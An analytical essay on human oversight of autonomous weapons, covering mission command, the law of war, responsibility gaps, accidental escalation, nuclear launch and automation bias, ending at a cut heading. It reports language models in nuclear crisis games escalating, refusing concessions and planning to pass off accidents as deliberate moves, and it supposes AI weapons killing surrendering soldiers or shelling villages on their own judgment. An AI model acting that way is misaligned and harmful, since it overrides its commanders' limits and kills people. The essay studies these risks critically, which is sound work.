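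Armies will therefore rarely be able to prove that a weapon is safe everywhere, so approving it for specific conditions is more realistic. A weapon that passed its tests against tanks on an evacuated stretch of front would need new tests before it was used against vans on a supply road. Engineers would also have to repeat the relevant tests whenever they retrained the software or the enemy changed its camouflage.

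## Command, responsibility and the law of war

A second military argument for human oversight, separate from the one about reliability, is that force is useful only if it serves a commander's purpose, and an army can correct its use of force only if someone answers for it. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy tanks on a road, and half an hour later the two sides agree a ceasefire. If the drones attack anyway, they may harm the army that launched them by restarting the war, even if they identify every tank correctly.

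### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Armies already use mission command to keep force directed at its purpose when nobody can give new orders. A commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. US Army doctrine bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A lieutenant who knows the purpose of an attack can still act sensibly after losing radio contact.

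*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) recommends the seven principles of mission command as a guide to using such weapons. Michael, an Air Force major, values them because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker and put people and trust at the centre. A commander can follow all seven when deciding how to use an autonomous weapon without the weapon itself being a subordinate, even though it seems to fit that role because it also acts when radio contact is lost.

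Suppose a lieutenant has orders to destroy a howitzer so that a supply column can pass at dawn. On arrival, the lieutenant learns that the column has taken another road and sees families sheltering beside the howitzer. Destroying it would still follow the order but would no longer serve its purpose, so a good lieutenant holds fire and reports back. A drone with software that recognises howitzers would fire, because the software has no information about the purpose of the order.

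Engineers could give a more capable system the reason for an order as well as the order itself. An AI agent that had been told about the column and could follow the radio traffic might also hold fire. But the same freedom would let it shell a nearby village if it calculated that this served the column better. Commanders accept a similar risk with lieutenants because they have trained with them, can question them afterwards and can court-martial them. With a machine, they would have to rely on testing, which is hardest for the unexpected situations in which initiative is valuable.

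US policy currently rules out this kind of initiative, since a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or ask a person for input. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026), who writes for the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, reads the rule as forbidding the weapon to continue "under a broader intent". Deveraux points out that the rule burdens units with poor communications.

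The restriction still seems right for now. A weapon on a bounded mission does less than a lieutenant could, but the commander knows its limits. The commander then has to anticipate what a lieutenant would notice on the spot. If a ceasefire is possible that afternoon, a ten-minute mission is much safer than a three-hour one.

### What the law requires before and after launch

The law of war places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon and time, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

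Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties most fully, addresses several of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* contains the same three duties. These duties bind people, so the law does not require a drone to understand proportionality, but the people who launch it must have good grounds to expect that its attacks will be proportionate.

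They can make some of the necessary judgments well in advance, but others depend on facts that change.

| Judgment | What people can settle before launch | What may change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is this type of object a lawful target? | Usually all of it, for tanks or radars | The crew may surrender |
| Is this particular object of that type? | How certain the software must be | The software makes the identification itself |
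| How much is destroying it worth? | Its value to the current plan | The plan, or the enemy's |
| How many civilians would the attack harm? | An estimate for the area and hour | People move |
| Which weapon, what time, what warning? | Nearly everything | Little |
| Should the attack stop? | The conditions for stopping | Whether those conditions arise |

Changes in military advantage are easy to overlook, because a target's value seems more stable than the number of people near it. Suppose the enemy plans an assault for the morning, and a commander accepts a small risk to civilians for each ammunition truck the drones destroy. If the enemy cancels the assault at midnight, destroying another truck achieves much less but endangers just as many people. A limit on civilian risk that was proportionate at ten in the evening could be excessive by one in the morning, even if the drones have worked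 perfectly.

The treaty also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a drone's camera records a school bus but no person sees it, it is debatable whether anything has become apparent. A commander who relied on that doubt would be using the lack of supervision as a defence. Tight limits on the weapon and conditions for stopping an attack are a better way to address the problem.

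Distinction is hardest when the targets are people. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who argues that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant", let alone whether that person is wounded or surrendering. Deveraux replies that armies could restrict autonomous weapons to equipment, and that software may eventually learn to recognise surrender. The restriction would help a great deal, but tank crews can surrender too, so it removes the problem completely only for uncrewed targets, such as some radars.

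Some officers think that obeying the law is not enough. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, imagines an autonomous MQ-9 Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a crowded city. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then kills them and several bystanders, though one block later there would have been no bystanders. DiNapoli considers the strike lawful but asks whether a human would have waited longer.

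The example is weaker than it looks. If the fighters were certain to reach the empty block and waiting had no drawback, waiting was arguably a feasible precaution, which would make the strike unlawful. If they might have escaped, a human could have fired too. Programmers could also tell the drone to wait whenever it expects a clearer shot. The example does show that the law often permits more than one choice, and that someone has to decide how much extra risk of losing the target is worth taking to save a bystander. A commander can decide this before launch, but only if they consider it then.

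### The responsibility gap

The best-known philosophical argument against these weapons concerns what happens after an unlawful killing. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly and knows that they are surrendering. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for what the machine did:

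1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot justly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Another reason is practical, since courts cannot deter war crimes if there is never anyone to prosecute.

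The designers escape responsibility for two reasons. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. More fundamentally, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares the designers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

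The premise about the commander is the most controversial. Armies usually say that whoever orders an attack is responsible for it, as an artillery officer is when a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its choice without determining it, so punishing the commander would be unfair.

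Sparrow argues that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind people would take seriously. Destroying a drone would not count as punishment. A machine that could suffer in that way would have moral claims, so sending it to war in place of people would still put such a being at risk. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could long remain too independent for anyone else to be responsible for what they do, while still being too simple to bear responsibility themselves. He sees child soldiers as a similar case.

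Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison against him. They accept that a child can commit a killing for which nobody is fully responsible, if the parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But an army that arms children has no such excuse. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is responsible for the people they killed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, even if they are nearly competent. By the same reasoning, commanders and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings.

 

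This seems the better argument, because it does not require the commander to foresee the particular crime. A commander who knows that the machine may choose its own ends is reckless to launch it.

### A failure nobody could have foreseen

Present-day weapons fail in more ordinary ways. Suppose a drone designed to attack tanks passes every test, and its commander sends it to an evacuated area within its approved limits. Low sun on a wet road causes the drone to mistake an ambulance for a tank and destroy it. The testers had not thought of that combination and could not reasonably have been expected to.

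Sparrow's argument does not apply to this drone, because it has not chosen any ends of its own. He would treat it like a stray shell and hold the commander responsible, but the commander has done nothing wrong. The commander would probably not be guilty under criminal law either, since war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, but a drone cannot commit a crime. Bell (2025) warns in *Navigating the Minefield* that algorithms strain the law's usual test of what a reasonable commander would have done. A reasonable commander would also have launched this drone.

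Simpson and Müller handle the case by separating responsibility from blame. They compare weapons to bridges. A regulator decides how strong a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller call the required standard the tolerance level. For a weapon, public authorities would set this level, engineers would meet it, and commanders would stay within the approved conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, someone might still owe compensation for any deaths, but nobody would be to blame.

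They attach two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The first condition is demanding because it requires comparing soldiers with software, and armies have rarely published such comparisons.

Officials who approve a weapon have less of an excuse than the commander who launches it for calling a mistaken attack unforeseeable. Suppose tests show that a drone wrongly attacks fewer than one in 10,000 of the harmless objects it encounters. If the army's drones encounter 50,000 such objects, they could still attack as many as five. Officials cannot foresee which five, but they can foresee the number and must be able to justify it. If a drone hits an ambulance, they must also investigate, because a second such attack in the same lighting conditions would be foreseeable.

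A real gap in responsibility remains if a weapon has learned a goal its makers did not intend and no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody knew they were launching anything like Sparrow's machine, so the charge of negligence fails. The army can still compensate the victims and withdraw the weapon, but it cannot name a culprit. Sparrow accepts that conventional accidents sometimes end this way too, and objects only to weapons for which this outcome is typical. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often such failures happen.

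In practice, blame may also fall on the wrong person. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to DiNapoli, the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or deployed the controls faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A rule that the commander is always responsible would make it easier to blame the wrong person.

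DiNapoli would trace each failure to its source. Suppose a commander orders a drone to attack a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. The commander may be at fault for describing the target too loosely. If the drone misidentified yellow as blue, its designers and testers may be responsible. If it could never distinguish the two colours and nobody told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible. This approach is fairer, but it works only if the weapon keeps good records, and an army can use a long list of contributors to avoid blaming anyone.

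### Deveraux, DiNapoli and Vance

Deveraux and DiNapoli both focus on human judgment exercised well before the final moments of an attack. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to spell out what commanders must do before they launch an autonomous weapon, which the directive largely leaves open. Under this proposal, planners and operators would need a certificate. Policy would state which commanders may authorise which weapons, with the most controversial ones reserved for higher headquarters. Staffs would work through a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. After a mistaken attack, investigators would report to a shared database like the one the military uses for aviation accidents.

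These are practical proposals, and the database would help make a surprising failure foreseeable the next time. Deveraux also argues, more broadly, that people always control these weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide where to use them. This is less convincing, because by that definition no weapon could ever be out of control. The word "control" would then no longer help anyone tell a good weapon from a bad one, whereas the certificates and checklists do.

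DiNapoli calls human control of a weapon meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in the others. He compares this to a father who lets his own well-taught child walk ahead but takes a neighbour's child by the hand near a road. A system that its developers do not understand would fail this standard, even if an operator gave it instructions. DiNapoli would also apply the standard to software that recommends targets.

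DiNapoli's version is weaker than the one most treaty supporters want, because he does not require anyone to be able to stop an attack. He and Deveraux could therefore both approve letting drones with no radio link search for tanks for an hour. Deveraux would ask whether a certified staff had planned the search properly, and DiNapoli would ask whether testing had been thorough enough to make up for the missing supervision.

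Vice President JD Vance set what sounds like a stricter rule on 28 May 2026, when he told more than 900 new officers at the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Vance to USAFA Grads*). He asked them to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers, and to use technology without submitting to it. He argued on moral grounds, endorsing Pope Leo XIV's recent warning about AI and telling the officers to ensure that lethality can "coexist with our heart and our conscience" (The Gazette, 2026).

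Taken literally, Vance's rule would forbid the search for tanks, because software would decide which crews died. If launching the drones counts as the decision, the rule would permit the search, and Vance would agree with Deveraux. His graduation speech did not settle that question or change policy. It does show that human decisions have support at the top of an administration whose defence secretary has made speed the priority. Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who had said that a human in the loop would lose, still disagreed that July. Stassis (2026) took the headline *'Let the AI do it'* from his advice.

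### Whether troops, allies and the public would object

Surveys are better evidence of what troops think than the applause for Vance, because newly commissioned officers are unlikely to show disapproval of a vice president at their own graduation. Michael describes a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of American troops who direct air strikes from the ground, though his summary gives no sample size or percentages. These troops saw drones as "riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft", but troops with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. The researchers concluded that troops in direct contact with the enemy would be reluctant to leave decisions to machines.

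The survey asked about uncrewed aircraft in general, and most American drones at the time had human pilots on the ground, so some of the distrust may have been about the pilots' distance more than about software making decisions. The effect of experience suggests that the distrust could fade. That would be welcome if the weapons deserved trust, but familiarity can also make people careless. The Air Force now faces a similar problem with AI agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with the agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

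DiNapoli predicts that allies and other states would "surely" support the United States if it adopted meaningful human control. In Geneva, 42 governments backed that phrase. But signing a statement is easy, and it does not follow that an ally would refuse to share bases or intelligence with a country that dropped human approval.

Bell describes how naval rules at the start of the First World War required submarines to stop merchant ships and ensure the crew's safety before sinking them. Germany abandoned this restraint out of military necessity in February 1915, because surfacing left its submarines vulnerable and the British blockade was hurting it badly. That May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,100 civilians, and Germany later cut back the attacks under international pressure. It resumed them in 1917, which helped to bring the United States into the war and contributed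 to Germany's defeat.

But those submarines all had human crews and captains who chose the targets. The outrage was about dead civilians, not a lack of human control. The United States also waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in the Second World War without a comparable loss of support. Bell thinks this was partly because its attacks were more closely tied to military objectives. Both cases suggest that foreign governments respond mainly to whom a weapon kills and whose side they are already on. If so, a state that dropped oversight would lose support mostly because it would make more visible mistakes, although having no one to answer for them could make the reaction worse.

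The effect on recruits and voters is harder to judge. People who say they dislike autonomous weapons may still enlist, or vote for a government that buys them, especially if the weapons keep soldiers out of danger. Useful evidence would show whether enlistment or support for a war fell after an army stopped requiring human approval, and whether it fell before or only after something went wrong.

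## Accidental escalation

The third military argument for human oversight is that when two rivals' automatic weapons meet, they can help start a war that no government wanted, even if they identify their targets correctly and stay within their commanders' limits. Each side can test its own weapons, but not against the other's secret software. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, complained that researchers had given this danger little systematic attention, and looked to the Cold War for lessons.

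### Two patrols in a strait

Imagine that two countries, A and B, claim the same strait and patrol it with armed, uncrewed boats. Neither wants a war, and both navies have written rules that seem defensive.

1. One of A's boats rounds a headland and finds one of B's boats 3 km away, closer than its rules allow. It switches on the radar that it would need to aim its weapons.
2. B's boat detects the radar. Such radars often come on just before an attack, so B's software jams it.
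3. A's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and launches two small armed drones before the boat can be sunk.
4. B's boat detects two objects flying towards it and opens fire.
5. A's boat fires back and reports the attack over its network, and other boats in both fleets switch to their wartime settings.

If each reaction takes two seconds, B's boat fires six seconds after the radar comes on. The duty officers on shore might not learn that the boats had met until after the fighting had started. Unlike the Patriot in 2003, neither boat has misidentified anything, and an investigator would find that both followed rules their navies had approved.

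Whether such an exchange grows or dies away depends on how strongly each side responds. As a crude model, suppose A's boats answer any hostile act with one *a* times as severe, and B's boats with one *b* times as severe. The exchange escalates if

**a × b > 1**

Ten responses reduce the severity to about a tenth if both figures are 0.8, and multiply it almost fourteenfold if both are 1.3. If one navy sets its boats to 0.9 and its rival's are set to 1.2, the exchange grows because the product is 1.08, even though the first navy might think it has built a calming system. Neither navy can work this out in advance, because each knows only its own figure.

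The combination of circumstances could matter even if it is rare. If one meeting in 10,000 sets off such an exchange and the boats meet 30 times a day, the chance of at least one exchange in a year is about two in three.

A person could stop the escalation at any step. The obvious point is before B's boat opens fire. B's officer has time to intervene in this case, because a drone flying at 50 metres a second takes a minute to cover 3 km. If A's boat had launched missiles at 700 metres a second, the officer would have had about four seconds.

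### The flash crash

The argument is based partly on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment fund's program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in an already volatile American market. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. American shares lost roughly a trillion dollars within minutes. The futures exchange then automatically stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and recovered most of the loss. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

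As in the strait, nobody intended the result, and each program made some sense on its own. But two navies have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt them both, and nobody can undo a sinking. The five-second pause also worked partly because the companies were still worth as much as they had been that morning, so buyers had a reason to return, whereas a battle gives both governments a new reason to fight.

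In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs everywhere react to the same price almost instantly, whereas boats have to be within range of each other, and a boat with eight missiles can fire only eight. Sending more boats takes hours and usually requires an order. A "flash war" would therefore probably destroy many of the boats in a strait and put both governments under great pressure to respond, but people would still decide whether to widen the fighting.

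### Why speed can favour striking first

Autonomous weapons could make governments more likely to choose war. "When Speed Kills" (Horowitz, 2019) examines these weapons' greater speed and the reduced human control over choices in battle, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's concern that a country fighting at machine speed may win faster but may also lose faster. A government that could lose before it has time to react has a reason to attack first.

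An example with invented numbers shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose peace is worth 100 points, winning a war 80 and losing one nothing. In a slow war, a country wins 55% of the time if it attacks first and 45% if it is attacked first. Attacking is then worth 44 points, while waiting is worth 100 if the rival holds back and 36 if it attacks. Attacking first therefore makes sense only for a government at least 88% sure that its rival is about to attack. In a fast war, suppose the attacker wins 90% of the time and the country it attacks wins 10%. The threshold falls to about 30%. A government that thinks an attack is 40% likely would do better to wait in the slow war and to strike in the fast one. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear an attack.

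Governments would have to guess most of these numbers. As AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out, a rival's AI is much harder to assess than its ships and tanks, which can be counted. Before the First World War, many planners wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and this belief helped to hurry Europe into war.

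### What people and language models did in crisis games

There is no well-documented case of two autonomous forces provoking each other into escalation, so most of the evidence comes from games. RAND, an American research institute, ran one with human players for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the report's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the game's scenario as a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and everyone has autonomous weapons. The machines escalated in ways players did not expect and could not manage. Players also put their weapons on different autonomy settings to signal resolve, which is worrying because it gives a government a reason to choose a riskier setting during a crisis.

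This was a single exploratory game with nothing to compare it to. It is decent evidence that experienced people can lose control this way, but it cannot show how often they would or whether requiring approval would have helped.

Newer simulations replace the players with language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

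At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit.

Payne also built in accidents. Each nuclear-level move had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made it knew this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, but that figure mostly reflects the odds Payne set. The models made at least 268 nuclear-level moves, or about 13 a game, and a 10% chance each time would produce an accident in roughly three-quarters of games. In two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move and an accident escalated it. Models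 also wrote about exploiting their own accidents, since the opponent might mistake them for deliberate boldness.

The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a five-point lead won the game, so a model that never conceded may simply have been playing to win. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Developers have since replaced all three models.

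Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how 107 national security experts and language models responded to a fictional US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, find this unsurprising because the models learned from a literature full of threats and resolve, with much less on how to de-escalate or accept defeat, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. They argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

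Payne's games provide even less evidence about armed boats. Credibility isn't a factor when software applies a rule about radar, and the games contained no weapons that could react to each other unless the "leaders" chose it. His results bear on a different danger, that officials ask a language model for advice in a crisis and it recommends escalation. Real crises usually have deadlines, so GPT-5.2's change in behavior under deadlines deserves attention there. To learn about weapons, researchers could have two teams write control software without seeing each other's rules, run the two systems against each other thousands of times, and count the battles that neither team intended. Half the runs should require a person to approve the first shot.

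### The case that automatic weapons keep the peace

Speed can also help the defender. If automatic defences in the invented war stopped most of a surprise attack, so that the attacker won only 45% of the time and the defender 55%, attacking first would be worth 36 points and waiting to be attacked would be worth 44. Even a government certain that an attack was coming would then do better to wait. The Phalanx is this kind of weapon. The gun only stops incoming fire, so it gives a rival little reason to shoot first.

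Supporters can add that leaders find it easier to hold back when nobody has died. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Wong similarly recalls that the first human deaths in her game "really raised the temperature".

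But if one side can accept losing an uncrewed boat, the other may feel free to sink it. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although the players in its wargame did not necessarily see the switch to uncrewed forces as a sign of weaker commitment. Clashes could become more frequent but less dangerous, and it's unclear which effect would be larger.

The Global Hawk also had a crew, who operated it from the ground, so its loss is a better argument for taking people out of aircraft than for taking them out of decisions. A navy with uncrewed boats is well placed to keep human approval, because it can forbid the boats to fire first without an officer's consent and accept that it will sometimes lose one. A captain with 300 sailors aboard can't accept that risk as readily, so automatic defence makes more sense for a crewed ship.

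Governments could also agree on rules for such meetings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which militaries would share information about deploying weapons that use machine learning. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the American and Chinese presidents agreed to do so in September 2026. The channel would be too slow to use within six seconds, but an official could use it an hour later to explain that the battle was a mistake.

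### Nuclear launch

States have reserved the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans more readily than any other. According to Horowitz, France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

The usual example of why human oversight matters for preventing accidental escalation is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when the early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. That system did not use machine learning. Newer software that did would have a different problem, because engineers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks for lack of real ones.

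Attacks are also far rarer than tanks near a front line. If the chance of an attack in a given year is one in 1,000 and the system raises a false alarm once a decade, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

The security-risk claim is weak for nuclear launch because speed gains so little. A state that can still retaliate after absorbing an attack, for instance from submarines at sea, does not have to fire within seconds. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning and respond. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear weapons are meant mostly for large targets chosen in advance, not moving vehicles, and that political leaders do not want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. A rival that automated its own launch would not win by doing so and would endanger itself.

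The premise that losing is worse than a malfunction also fails. An accidental launch could start a nuclear war, so the two harms in the earlier inequality are about equal and cancel out. Human control is then worth keeping if the accidental wars it prevents outnumber the defeats its delay causes. With a secure force, the delay should cause almost no defeats.

This depends on the force being secure. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case its leaders were killed. Accounts differ, but most suggest that if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. AI could revive fears of losing the ability to retaliate by helping to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, though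 Horowitz doubts that it will soon do this well enough for a disarming strike. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons are a more immediate problem, since AI Frontiers estimates that they cut decision time to less than ten minutes. A fast conventional war could have a similar effect if a government feared losing before it could make a considered nuclear decision.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers calls this an easy agreement, since neither man would have considered anything else. The agreement may still have been worth making, because a government that believes its rival's missiles are under human control has less reason to fear a sudden launch.

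In the United States, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the principle law. Liang reports that the draft bars the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". By mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two bills.

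It is less clear what has been agreed about other weapons. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In a fuller quotation, he ruled out autonomy for "major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). An encounter between two patrol boats in a strait would not be a major military action at first, but it could quickly become one. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

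Even the Senate's nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate. Liang notes that the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president with eight minutes left to decide could therefore make the final decision alone, using a list of targets that software had drawn up.

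## Human approval that has become a formality

Human approval is useful only if the person approving sometimes stops a bad attack. Otherwise, it takes time and achieves nothing. A president with eight minutes to check a list of nuclear targets faces an extreme version of this problem, but staff officers with long queues of ordinary targets face it far more often. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI.

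### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. It can lead a reviewer to approve a strike on a bus because software labelled it a missile launcher (an error of commission), or to overlook a real launcher because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). People can also reject a machine's correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The crew of the Vincennes did this when they disregarded correct data from their ship's computer.

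*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as fully tested.

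People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

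Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because good advice should make people change wrong answers. Participants also averaged only 53% correct during practice, on a question with two possible answers. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a poorly tested algorithm.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the researchers counted how often people switched to a wrong answer, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include the trials in which the advice was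 right, which were about half of the total. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as fully tested as for one still in testing, while the public switched about as often for either. West Point teaches cadets about AI and its limits, which may explain the difference. The results are encouraging about future officers, but they don't establish that training caused the gap, because the cadets did better in practice, averaging 77% against the public's 52%, and took the survey three years later.

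Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That figure probably overstates distrust, because the trial counts suggest it includes trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Reviewers in a real headquarters work in worse conditions than the participants did. The participants answered before seeing the machine's answer, and they judged only ten aircraft. A reviewer often sees the machine's recommendation first, and may have to judge hundreds of targets on a third night without sleep.

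Reliable software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as a system proves fast and consistent, military staff will question it less and drift from making decisions to supervising them.

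Better software is usually still worth having. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from half to a tenth. Wrong attacks per 1,000 targets fall from 50 to 18. But the reviewers now prevent two wrong attacks instead of 50, so their time is harder to justify.

### Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that searched data on people in Gaza and marked some of them as suspected militants. +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024 from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The article reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

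The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later articles often treat the two figures as settled. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats both, and The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes a researcher who says "we know" that Lavender erred in 10% of cases. Repeating the figures adds no evidence beyond the officers' testimony. The National's own investigation found that Israel had multiple times mistakenly hit Palestinians with no connection to Hamas, which is evidence of errors but not of a specific error rate.

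Kahn and colleagues think the early account that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

If officers approved names because they trusted the software too much, that was automation bias, and training might have helped. If commanders knew the error rate and wrote the rules to allow it, the officers were carrying out a policy, and better-trained officers would have approved much the same list. Both explanations could be partly true. In either case, checking that a target is a man would catch very few of the important mistakes, because a man the software had wrongly marked as a militant would pass.

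### What 20 seconds can achieve

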